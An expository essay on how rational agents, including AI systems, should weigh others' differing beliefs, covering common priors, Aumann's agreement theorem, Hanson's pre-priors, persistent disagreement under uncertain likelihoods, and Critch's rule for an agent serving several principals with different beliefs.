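# How an agent should account for other agents' different beliefs and perception

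## The view that disagreement is information

Agents such as people, robots and AI systems often hold different beliefs about the same facts, and they may perceive the world through different senses or sensors. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several views on how an agent should account for such differences. On the view that disagreement is information, rational agents hold different opinions only because they have observed different things. Formally, this is the assumption of a common prior. All agents start from the same probabilities, their prior, and any difference between their current probabilities, their posteriors, comes from what they have observed since. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic defence of this assumption in the 1960s. Aumann (1976) reports his argument in *Agreeing to Disagree*: agents who have always had exactly the same information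 have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

The defence of this view is strongest from the perspective of an agent in a dispute, which has reason to reconsider whether or not the other agent has the same evidence. Suppose one agent puts the chance of rain at 0.7 and another puts it at 0.3. If they have the same evidence, something else must have influenced at least one estimate, and the first agent needs a reason to trust that influence in its own case but not in the other's. If their evidence differs, the estimate of 0.3 is a sign of something the first agent has not seen.

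### Types and the hierarchy of beliefs

In three papers published in 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi tackled the problem of analysing games whose players do not know each other's beliefs or preferences. How a player should act depends on its beliefs about the facts, about the other players' beliefs, about their beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi made this manageable by assigning each player a type, which is a full description of its private characteristics. Each type has a probability distribution over the facts and the other players' types. Those types have distributions too, so anyone with the list of types can work out a player's beliefs about others' beliefs to any depth.

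A small example of Aumann's shows how. The world is in one of four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and the question is whether the event E = {1, 4} has occurred. Agent A's sensor can only distinguish {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and Agent B's can only distinguish {1, 2, 3} from {4}. Each agent therefore has two possible types, one for each reading of its sensor.

- If A has seen {1, 2}, it gives E a probability of 1/2. It is certain that B has seen {1, 2, 3}, and so certain that B's probability for E is 1/3.
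- If A has seen {3, 4}, it also gives E 1/2, but it thinks B's probability is as likely to be 1 as 1/3.
- If B has seen {1, 2, 3}, it gives E 1/3. It puts 2/3 on A being certain of B's opinion and 1/3 on A being unsure of it.
- If B has seen {4}, it is certain of E, and certain that A is unsure of B's opinion.

B's two entries already contain third-order beliefs, which are B's beliefs about A's beliefs about B's beliefs, and the reader can continue to any higher order.

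Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that this method can represent every hierarchy of beliefs that meets some minimal requirements of coherence. They built a single structure, which game theorists call the universal type space, with a type for each such hierarchy. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, add that a model of a given hierarchy may need infinitely many states. They also illustrate that a type can hold false beliefs. In their two-state example, one agent is sure that Harsanyi's name is spelled "Harsaniy" and that both agents agree on this, while the other agent is a game theorist who knows it is spelled "Harsanyi".

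Describing agents by types does not require assuming a common prior, which is an additional condition. A common prior exists if every type's beliefs can be derived from a single distribution over the states by conditioning on what that type has seen, which means ruling out the states that do not fit it and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1. In the four-state example, the uniform distribution is a common prior. Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, a talk on how economists have misunderstood Harsanyi, reserves the term "incomplete information" for situations with no common-knowledge assumptions.

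### Aumann's agreement theorem

Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann's theorem is that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the agents have quite different evidence.

In the proof, each agent's sensor divides the possible states into cells, and the agent learns only which cell contains the true state. A cannot rule out any state in its own cell, so it cannot rule out that B is in any B-cell that overlaps it. If B is in such a cell, B cannot rule out any A-cell that overlaps that one, and so on. Let S be the set of all states that such a chain can reach from the true state. Whatever is common knowledge holds everywhere in S, and S consists of whole cells of A and also of whole cells of B. Suppose it is common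 knowledge that A's posterior for E is a and B's is b. Then A's posterior is a in each of its cells within S, and since the probability of E given S is a weighted average of those posteriors, it is also a. By the same reasoning, it is b. Because the agents share a prior, they assign the same probability to E given S, so a = b. The argument uses the common prior only in this last step, but without it the argument does not link a and b. Aumann called the result mathematically trivial once the framework is in place.

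Two agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. If the true state in the example is 1, A's probability for E is 1/2, B's is 1/3, and each knows both figures. But the figures are not common knowledge, because B cannot rule out state 3, in which A would not know whether B's figure is 1/3 or 1.

A and B can close the gap by announcing their posteriors in turn. A announces 1/2, which gives B no information, since A would have announced 1/2 whatever its sensor showed. B announces 1/3, which rules out state 4 for both of them. If A had seen {3, 4}, it would now know that the state is 3 and would drop to 0. Because A instead repeats 1/2 after hearing B's announcement, B learns that A saw {1, 2}, so the state is 1 or 2, and B moves to 1/2. Their posteriors are now equal and common knowledge.

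John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that any such exchange must end in agreement if there are finitely many states. Each informative announcement splits a cell of the listener's information partition, and this can happen only finitely many times. When the splitting stops, the posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

The agents do not always reach the answer that their pooled evidence would support. Suppose A and B each see a different fair coin, and the question is whether the two coins match. Each gives a probability of 1/2 whatever it has seen, so they agree at once, although their combined evidence settles the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1 exchanging opinions leads to the same answer as exchanging evidence. In the coin example,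 a slight bias is enough to remove the problem. If B's coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, A will say 0.51 if it saw heads and 0.49 if it saw tails, so B can tell whether the coins match.

### How much another opinion should count

An agent should treat another agent's differing opinion as evidence about what that agent has seen, and give it as much weight as what that agent has seen warrants. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reproduces, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". But a summary can leave out how much information it is based on, which greatly affects how much weight it should get.

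Aumann gives an example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A has seen three heads and a tail, and says 2/3. B says 1/3, but how far A should move depends on the tosses behind that figure. If B saw a single tail, the pooled evidence is three heads and two tails, and A should move to 4/7. If B saw one head in four tosses, the pooled evidence is balanced and A should move to 1/2. If B saw three heads in ten, A should move to 7/16, which is closer to B's original view than to A's. An agent that does not know how much the other has seen needs a probability distribution over that as well, and the two may have to exchange opinions for several rounds before they agree. An agent also needs to account for overlapping evidence, since ten agents who all heard the same report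 supply only one piece of evidence.

The rule also relies on knowing how the other agent perceives the world. B could learn from A's repeated 1/2 only because B knew which states A's sensor separates. Suppose B wrongly believes that A's sensor separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}, and the true state is 2. A says 1/2, B says 1/3 and A says 1/2 again, as before. B now concludes that A saw {1, 3} and rules out the true state. B ends up with the same number as A, but because of a false belief about what A saw.

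Aumann noticed that his theorem assumes common knowledge of how each agent gets its information. He argued that this loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how information about it reaches each agent. This is formally right, since B's uncertainty about A's sensor becomes uncertainty about which of these fuller states is the actual one. But the common prior must then cover sensors too, so agents that have never met must start with the same probabilities about how each of them perceives. For a population with many kinds of sensors, this is a much stronger assumption than a common prior about the weather.

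### Does rationality require a common prior?

The best-known argument against the common prior uses Aumann's theorem. If people had common priors, they could not publicly disagree about anything, but apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so their priors differ. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes this argument from the economist Stephen Morris. Aumann had already seen that his result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he did not find it conclusive, because people who respect each other's judgment may still suspect each other of systematic bias and so not take stated opinions at face value.

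Lederman goes further, replying that Aumann's proof requires the agents to have common knowledge of which prior they share, and common knowledge that both update by conditioning on true evidence and know what they know. Harsanyi's reasoning supports only the claim that rational agents do in fact share a prior. A six-state example shows why the difference matters. Suppose A's sensor shows which of {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the true state, B's shows which of {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} does, and both agents estimate the probability of E = {1, 4, 5}. The true state is 1, where both have a uniform prior, so A's posterior is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. In states 4, 5 and 6, B would have had a different prior, one that makes state 6 four times as likely as any other state, so its posterior would still have been 1/3. A's posterior is 1/2 in every state. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge,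 so announcing them reveals nothing, and the agents continue to disagree indefinitely although they share a prior.

An onlooker also cannot infer different priors from a long disagreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that any finite series of stated probabilities can be the opening of a conversation between two rational agents with a common prior, unless one agent declares certainty and the other does not agree at once. Two agents can therefore repeat different probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Such a conversation can be built by adding states that one agent can rule out and the other cannot. Suppose neither agent can distinguish a state in E, with weight 3/4, from a state outside E, with weight 1/4. A third state, also outside E, has weight 2, and only B can rule it out. A opens with 1/4, since 3/4 divided by 3 is 1/4.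 B says 3/4, which tells A that the third state is ruled out, so A says 3/4 as well. More layers of this kind produce longer disagreements. The argument from public disagreement is therefore weaker than it looks. The same theorem also makes the common prior very hard to refute by observation, which is not a point in its favour.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, raises a different objection. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, an agent's preferences determine both its probabilities and its utilities. Economists let utilities differ from person to person without asking for a reason, and Morris asks why they don't treat probabilities the same way. Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, answers that the two mean different things, since calling an event unlikely doesn't mean that one cares little about what happens if it occurs.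 That seems right, and it explains why a difference in probabilities calls for an explanation when a difference in tastes does not, but it doesn't show that no good explanation exists.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul questioned whether the common prior assumption is meaningful. He argued that if the states in a model are only a notation for the agents' present hierarchies of belief, then there was no earlier stage at which the agents held a prior, common or otherwise. Dekel and Gul make the related point in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that whatever justifies a commonly known model of the situation does not also justify a prior over its states.

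Bonanno and Nehring answer with an example of Gul's own. A knows whether it is raining. B does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. A thinks these two figures equally likely, rain or no rain, and all this is common knowledge. No common prior fits. If B's figure is equally likely to be 0.4 in rain and in dry weather, then it carries no information about rain, and rain should be just as likely when B says 0.4 as when B says 0.5. Now consider a contract with these payments:

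| | B's probability is 0.4 | B's probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A expects 0.11 from the contract whether or not it rains. B expects 0.12, whichever probability it holds. Both expectations are common knowledge, and both agents would gladly trade the contract at 0.115. Bonanno and Nehring proved that, for two agents, a weak form of the common prior condition holds exactly when there is no such gap, meaning that there is no aspect of their beliefs about which they agree to disagree. This gives the common prior a meaning in terms of present beliefs, with no need for an earlier stage. It answers Gul on what the assumption means but leaves open why a rational agent should satisfy it. The mathematics extends to more than two agents, but Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether the condition is still natural.

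Agents that track each other's beliefs only to a limited depth could also never check whether those beliefs are consistent with a common prior. For any finite number n, and any finite model in which the agents' priors rule out the same states, there is another finite model with a common prior in which the agents have the same beliefs as in the first, up to order n. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proved that among all the beliefs that agents could have about each other's types, those consistent with a common prior have measure zero. As the number of agents grows, the consistent beliefs take up a smaller share of the dimensions. The result doesn't account for how agents form their beliefs, and agents with the same education or the same training data may well end up with similar ones. But in a large and mixed population, a common prior would need some such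 cause.

### Hanson's pre-priors

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) gives a reason for agents to have a common prior, rather than simply asserting that they should. Every prior has an origin, such as genes, upbringing or, for a machine, a designer. Hanson represents an agent's beliefs about that origin by a pre-prior, the probabilities the agent would assign if it did not yet know which priors it and the others were going to receive. Pre-priors may differ between agents. Hanson requires only that each agent's prior equal its pre-prior conditioned on the fact that the agents received these particular priors, a condition he calls pre-rationality. In symbols, q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E) for every event E, where q is the agent's pre-prior and p is its prior.

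Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one thinks the universe is probably infinite and the other thinks it is probably finite. The first also believes that their priors could just as easily have been swapped, and that a swap would have had nothing to do with the size of the universe. Her pre-prior must then give an infinite universe the same probability whether or not the priors were swapped. Pre-rationality requires that probability to equal her actual prior in one case and her colleague's prior in the other, so if the two priors differ, she is not pre-rational. To keep her view and be pre-rational, she must believe that the process that produced her prior tracked the truth better than the one that produced her colleague's.

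Ordinary science gives little support for beliefs like that. If optimism were hereditary, Mendel's laws imply that siblings would inherit the gene for it at random, regardless of whether optimism was warranted.

Hanson's "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes" shows that agents must have the same prior if they agree enough about where their priors came from, but may keep different ones if they disagree about that.

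Critics have also questioned pre-rationality itself. In the discussion under *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, a reader supposes that he would have had much less rational beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages. He would regard that other self as mistaken, and asks whether this makes him irrational. Hanson concedes that somebody who thinks "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational in his sense, and says he was targeting the claim that sane people who consider each other sane can still have different priors. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument not clearly right but worth careful thought, and describes the condition as a demand that an agent treat the details of its own creation like an update on evidence. If a designer tosses a coin to decide whether a machine starts with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for some unrelated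 event, pre-rationality would require the machine to treat the toss as evidence about the event, which is absurd. Hanson's argument shows clearly that the machine has good reason to distrust its starting point, but doesn't establish what it should believe instead.

### Reaching agreement on weaker assumptions

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* argues that some outcomes are still ruled out when agents lack a common prior. For example, Ziv Hellman proved that if priors are close by a suitable measure, posteriors that are common knowledge are close as well. Recent work in computer science studies how much agents need to have in common to reach agreement in practice, and how long they must talk.

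*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of a common prior with a condition on each party's track record. Its standard case is a doctor and a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things missing from the data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day they take turns stating a prediction between 0 and 1 for a new case, until their latest predictions differ by at most ε. Then both learn the outcome. Each party must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, across all the days on which the conversation reached a given round and the party predicted 0.6 just after the other predicted 0.4, the outcomes must average 0.6. The party needs no prior for this and no theory of how the other thinks, and an efficient procedure can turn any predictive model into one that approximately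 satisfies the condition.

If both parties are calibrated in this way, then over a long enough run of days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. When a calibrated party replies to a prediction with one that differs by more than ε, the reply's squared error is lower than the earlier prediction's by more than ε², on average over such days. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0. If the parties kept disagreeing for K rounds on more than a fraction δ of the days, the total fall would exceed Kδε², so K cannot be larger than 1/(ε²δ). The parties therefore reach agreement with better predictions than either started with, and longer conversations bring larger improvements.

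With ε and δ both at 0.1, the worst-case bound is 1,000 rounds, which is too many for a doctor in practice. For predictions about d quantities at once, the bound grows to d/(ε²δ). It falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds, if the parties only name the action they think best and stop when each finds the other's choice nearly as good as its own. This lower bound doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes. In a group, one party can serve as a hub that is calibrated towards everyone else, while the others only need to be calibrated towards the hub.

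If two Bayesians, meaning agents that update their probabilities by conditioning on evidence, share a correct prior, the same method recovers computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2005 theorem about a single conversation, with a bound of the same order. Without a shared prior, the method does not help with a single conversation, because calibration requires many similar cases and knowledge of their outcomes. A one-off dispute between strangers has neither.

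*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the single conversation but lets the priors differ. N agents, some human and some AI, must agree to within ε on M tasks with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Each task has at most D possible states, and the agents know each other's cells, which Nayebi compares to having a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs to others and reason with those beliefs. The agents pass on their current estimates until their cells are so fine that some common prior fits all their posteriors, and then continue with Aaronson's method. For two agents and one task, the number of messages is at most of the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²). In general it is of the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), even if each message is only "high", "medium" or "low" relative to a shared reference estimate.

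The term D is the extra communication needed when agents lack a common prior, and it can be large. A situation with twenty yes-or-no features has about a million states, while the other term is only 10,000 when ε and δ are 0.1. Nayebi also proved that some tasks require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever procedure the agents use. His proof assumes the agents share a prior, so this bound covers only the communication needed to pass information around, and different priors add to it.

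To prove the upper bound, Nayebi assumes that as long as agents disagree, one of them will soon hear a message it didn't expect, which splits one of its cells. This holds while some agent still has private information to reveal. But the assumption fails for two agents with identical sensors who know each other's priors. If one is at 0.7 and the other at 0.3, each announces exactly the number the other expected, so no cell splits and they can go on announcing the same numbers indefinitely.

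## The view that some differences never resolve

When two agents have nothing left to tell each other and still disagree, only new evidence can bring them together. The standard reason to expect that it will comes from Savage, who argued in 1954 that a Bayesian agent who gives the truth any probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. Two such agents who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however far apart they start. A common prior would then be a fair approximation for agents with a long shared history, even if rationality does not require one.

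Savage's argument assumes that the agents know their observation function, which is how likely each observation is in each state of the world. In practice an agent has only a likelihood model, its own belief about those probabilities, and likelihood models can differ as much as priors do. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives the example of two economists who read an estimate showing that peers influence each other's behaviour. The one who expected little influence is more likely to doubt the data or the method, so the estimate changes her belief less. On the view that some differences never resolve, such disagreement can last for ever, and an agent should plan for others who will never agree with it.

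### Disagreement after endless shared evidence

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, two agents watch the same endless series of signals, each of them a or b, and want to know whether the state is A or B. In the textbook version they know that a turns up with probability 0.75, say, in state A and 0.25 in state B, so the long-run share of a's settles the matter. Now let the agents be slightly unsure of these figures. Each has a density f_A(ρ) for the long-run share ρ of a's that it would see in state A, and another, f_B(ρ), for state B. After endless signals both know ρ exactly, and the series holds no further information about the state. By Bayes' rule, an agent's final odds on A are

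prior odds on A × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ).

If the agent thinks every share is possible in both states, this ratio is finite and the agent's prior always has some influence on its beliefs. That influence is not always negligible when the uncertainty is small, as a numerical version of their example shows.

Suppose agent 1 is 99 percent sure that the long-run share of signals matching the true state will be within 0.005 of 0.76. Agent 2 is just as sure that it will be within 0.005 of 0.74. Each spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over all possible shares, in the same way for both states. Agent 1 starts by giving state A a probability of 1/3, and agent 2 starts by giving it 2/3.

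- If the share of a's is 0.76, agent 1's ratio is about 9,900 and it becomes practically certain of A. For agent 2 this share lies outside both ranges that it expected, around 0.74 and 0.26. Its ratio is 1, so it decides that the signals are uninformative and stays at 2/3.
- If the share is 0.74, agent 2 becomes practically certain of A and agent 1 stays at 1/3.
- If the share is 0.5, both keep their priors.

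Whatever the share, the agents end up at least about 1/3 apart. Before the first signal, each is 99 percent sure that it will learn the state and that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that such a case exists arbitrarily close to every textbook model, even one in which both agents expect the same signal probabilities. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that this is worse than an occasional failure to agree, because the final beliefs differ on every possible series of signals. Aumann's theorem does not apply because these agents have different priors about how the signals work.

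Agent 2 learns nothing from a share of 0.76, which is odd because 0.76 is much closer to 0.74 than to 0.26. With smoother densities it would learn something, and how much depends on how fast its density falls away from the share it expected. If the density falls exponentially, as a normal distribution does, a small surprise still counts as overwhelming evidence for A, and the disagreement vanishes as the uncertainty shrinks. If it falls only as a power of the distance, the disagreement persists. Suppose both agents start with a probability of 1/2 for A and their densities fall as the inverse square of the distance. If they expect shares of 0.8 and 0.7, each believes they will end up about 0.04 apart. If they expect 0.9 and 0.6, each believes the gap will be 0.26. So the lasting gap can be small when the likelihood models are close, and the example with narrow ranges is an extreme case.

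Densities of the second kind arise in ordinary cases, such as when an agent would use a normal distribution but does not know its variance. An agent also has good reason to allow for uncertainty about what its signals mean. For example, traces of nuclear material at one site suggest a secret weapons programme, and traces at three sites suggest it more strongly, but traces in every building in the country suggest a faulty instrument.

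The result matters less for agents that interact only for a while. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that if the uncertainty is small enough, the agents' beliefs come close together and stay close for any chosen length of time before they diverge again. A common prior can therefore be a good approximation in the medium run, but the medium run may be short. In one of their numerical cases, the agents know the signal probabilities to about three decimal places, and the expected gap between their beliefs still starts to grow quickly after about 30 signals.

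Expecting the other agent never to learn can also change what an agent does today. Suppose an asset will pay 1 if the state is A and nothing otherwise. Its owner gives A a probability of 1/3, and a buyer who can name the price gives it 2/3. If the buyer offers 1/3 now, the owner accepts, and the buyer expects to gain 1/3. In the textbook model the two trade at once, because the buyer expects them to agree later, when there will be nothing left to gain. With a little uncertainty of the kind above, the buyer expects to learn the state while the owner's probability stays at 1/3. The buyer then waits, because buying at 1/3 only if the signals point to A gives an expected gain of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is more than the 1/3 from buying now.

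### Sharing how to read the evidence

These two agents never try to persuade each other about what the signals mean. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study a population whose members do. Each agent i has a belief μ_i(θ) in each hypothesis θ, and a likelihood model l_i(s | θ), the probability it expects for signal s if θ is true. One network of weights, a_ij, describes how much agent i listens to agent j's beliefs. A second network, b_ij, describes how much it listens to j's likelihood model. The two can differ, since a person may take over somebody's way of framing an issue and still reject their conclusion. In every period each agent takes three steps:

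1. It pools the likelihood models it hears: l_i(s | θ) ∝ ∏_j l_j(s | θ)^b_ij, scaled so that the probabilities of all signals add up to 1.
2. It pools the beliefs it hears in the same way: m_i(θ) ∝ ∏_j μ_j(θ)^a_ij.
3. It observes a signal s of its own and applies Bayes' rule with the pooled likelihood model: μ_i(θ) ∝ l_i(s | θ) m_i(θ).

Suppose two agents give each other equal weight and there are only two possible signals. Under hypothesis θ, one agent expects the first signal with probability 0.9, and the other agent expects it with probability 0.5. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.671 for the first signal and √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.224 for the second. These add up to 0.894, so the pooled probability of the first signal is 0.671/0.894 = 0.75. In terms of odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 pool to 3 to 1. A plain average would give 0.7, which is further from the more extreme figure of 0.9. Now suppose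 both agents expect the first signal with probability 0.25 under a rival hypothesis. Before pooling, that signal would have multiplied the first agent's odds on θ by 3.6 and the second's by 2. After pooling, it multiplies both by 3.

In log odds, the first step is a weighted average. Repeating it brings all the likelihood models to a common limit, and their differences shrink geometrically. Convergence requires that every agent can influence every other, at least indirectly, and that influence does not run in strict cycles. The limit pools the initial likelihood models in the same way, weighting each by its agent's long-run influence in the second network.

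Beliefs then settle, with probability 1 and exponentially fast, on the hypothesis that minimises

Σ_i π_i D(f_i ‖ l*(· | θ)),

as long as a single hypothesis does so. Here l* is the shared likelihood model, f_i is the true distribution of agent i's signals, and π_i is agent i's influence in the belief network. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. The belief network thus determines whose data count, and the other network determines what the data count as evidence for.

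The population can still be wrong. In Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides's example, two communities want to know whether a vaccine works, and 70 percent of people have had it. Community 1 expects 30 percent of severe cases to be among the vaccinated if the vaccine works and 70 percent if it does not. Community 2 is more demanding and expects 5 percent if it works and 80 percent if it does not. The true figure in both communities is 40 percent, which means the vaccine prevents about 71 percent of severe disease.

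Community 2 will nevertheless wrongly conclude that the vaccine does not work. Under its likelihood model, each vaccinated case is 16 times as likely if the vaccine does not work, while each unvaccinated case is only 4.75 times as likely if it does. Ten typical cases, four vaccinated and six not, shift community 2's odds by almost 6 to 1 toward the vaccine not working, but shift community 1's odds by more than 5 to 1 toward it working.

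If community 2 has 90 percent of the influence over beliefs and the two communities share only beliefs, both end up wrong. If they also share likelihood models, and community 1 has 90 percent of the influence over those, both end up right, because community 2 now reads its own cases by community 1's standard. If both influences are reversed, sharing likelihood models makes both communities end up wrong when they would otherwise have been right. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides proved that such rescue and corruption are possible more generally, in populations where a true hypothesis exists and nobody's likelihood model contradicts the definition of a hypothesis. Some pair of networks allows rescue whenever one agent misreads its own data and another would read those data correctly, and some pair allows corruption whenever one agent reads its data correctly and another would misread them.

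If every agent starts with an accurate likelihood model of its own data under the true hypothesis, sharing those models cannot help. If the agents' data also differ, for example because their sensors differ, sharing models can lead them all to a false conclusion. Suppose the vaccine works in both communities but less well in the first, where half of the severe cases are among the vaccinated, compared with 5 percent in the second. Each community's model matches its own data. If the communities share only beliefs, they learn the truth. But if community 2's model also spreads, and community 1 has most of the influence over beliefs, then community 1's moderate success looks like failure and both communities reject the vaccine. An agent therefore has reason to learn from another's conclusions while keeping its own model of what its sensors show, unless it has grounds to think that the other's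 model fits those sensors better.

The population's confidence does not show whether it has made such an error, because confidence grows at a rate that depends on how much better the winning hypothesis fits than its rivals, whether or not that hypothesis is true. The model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because its agents change their likelihood models only by talking, never because the data contradict them. Real agents might notice that they keep seeing more vaccinated patients than they expected under either hypothesis, and correct some of these errors. But the agents in Acemoglu and colleagues' model do learn from the data how the signals behave, and they can still disagree forever.

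### Acting for people who disagree

If some disagreements last, an agent cannot wait for the people it serves to agree. This applies to any agent that serves several people, such as a household robot, a company or an AI system that two countries own together. Harsanyi, who defended the common prior, also proposed that such an agent maximise a weighted sum of the people's utilities, with fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that this works only if the people have the same beliefs.

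The people are called principals. Principal j has the utility function U_j and the probabilities P_j, and E_j denotes expectations under P_j. A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible history of observations and actions. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, as judged by each principal's own beliefs. Critch's derivation for two principals is as follows.

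1. The agent can choose at random between policies at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
2. A single agent would maximise the same sum if it believed that a hidden coin had selected one of two worlds. With probability w₁ it is in a world where P₁ is correct and U₁ is the goal, and with probability w₂ in a world where P₂ is correct and U₂ is the goal.
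3. Such an agent would update its view of the coin by Bayes' rule. After observations o and actions a, its probability for world j is proportional to w_j P_j(o | a), where P_j(o | a) is the probability that principal j gave to those observations if the agent took those actions.
4. At every step the agent therefore chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁ | history, action] + w₂P₂(o | a) E₂[U₂ | history, action],

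given that it will follow the same rule later.

The coin is only a device used in the proof, so nobody has to believe in it. In the resulting recursion, the agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs and shifts priority towards whoever better predicted the agent's observations. The same holds for any number of principals. If they all have the same beliefs, the factors P_j(o | a) are equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

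Suppose two principals start with equal weights and forecast rain with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. If it rains, the rule multiplies each principal's weight by the probability it gave to rain, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing by their sum makes the new weights 0.40/0.55 ≈ 0.73 and 0.15/0.55 ≈ 0.27. If it stays dry, the new weights are 0.22 and 0.78. Each principal, going by its own forecast, expects its weight to rise from 0.50 to about 0.63, so both would agree to the rule.

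In Critch's main example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green, so they differ only in their likelihood models for the robot. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. An even split gives them 20 each. No robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can give both of them 27. Critch and Russell (2017) stress in *Servant of Many Masters* that neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour. It matters to the robot's decision only because they disagree about it, just as the answer to a trivia question matters to someone holding the stakes of a bet on it.

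The shift in priority can become extreme. Suppose one principal correctly gives rain a probability of 0.6 every day and the other gives it 0.5. Their relative weights change only slightly each day, but the changes multiply, and after a typical year the first principal's weight has grown about 1,500-fold relative to the other's. A principal that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses all its weight permanently.

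Critch also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account, so any remaining disagreement is settled. If Bob has seen something that Alice has not, Alice should want his information before she bets against him. Pareto optimality alone is also a weak requirement, because a policy that serves only Alice can meet it. The principals therefore still have to bargain over the initial weights, and each may prefer an outside option to some Pareto-optimal policies.

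### Unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet on the cake, but at least one of them is wrong about the robot's sensors. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in 1997. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives a formal test for it.

A trade based on different tastes can have the same mathematics as one based on different beliefs. In one example, Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so they swap fruit. In another, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the probability is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. In both trades, both parties judge themselves better off. But the oil bet depends on two beliefs that cannot both be right, while the fruit trade depends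 on a difference in tastes, which cannot be mistaken.

Banning every trade between people with different beliefs would go too far. In another of their examples, an inventor who gives her start-up a 90 percent chance of success offers an investor half the profit in return for the money she needs. He puts the chance at 30 percent and still finds the deal worthwhile. They disagree, but the deal does not depend on it, since both would also want it if they shared her belief. Gilboa and colleagues therefore say that one option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if two conditions hold:

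- everyone whom the change affects prefers the first option, going by their own beliefs;
- there is some single belief under which, if they all held it, they would all still prefer the first option.

The start-up deal passes, but the oil bet fails, and so does the cake bet if the alternative is an even split. Suppose Alice and Bob shared a probability p that the cake will look red. Alice would prefer the bet only if 30p > 20, which requires p > 2/3. Bob would prefer it only if 30(1 − p) > 20, which requires p < 1/3. No value of p satisfies both conditions, because the bet always gives them 30 between them in expectation, while the even split gives them 40.

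People who act on such disagreements can also be exploited. Gilboa and colleagues proved that if two people make a trade that fails the second condition, an onlooker who knows their utility functions but not their beliefs can work out a bet that both would accept from any position in which neither bears risk. The onlooker can keep a fee from this bet whatever happens.

How strict the test should be is open to dispute. Suppose Abigail and Bart have two units of income each. A joint investment would pay Abigail three and Bart nothing in one state, the reverse in a second, and four each in a third. Abigail is sure of the first state and Bart of the second. The investment passes the test because both would want it if they thought the three states equally likely, although neither believes the third is possible. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*,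 propose a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the option under each person's beliefs. The investment fails this test because, by Abigail's belief, Bart would lose everything. By contrast, Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the original test may be too narrow for agents who are not Bayesian.

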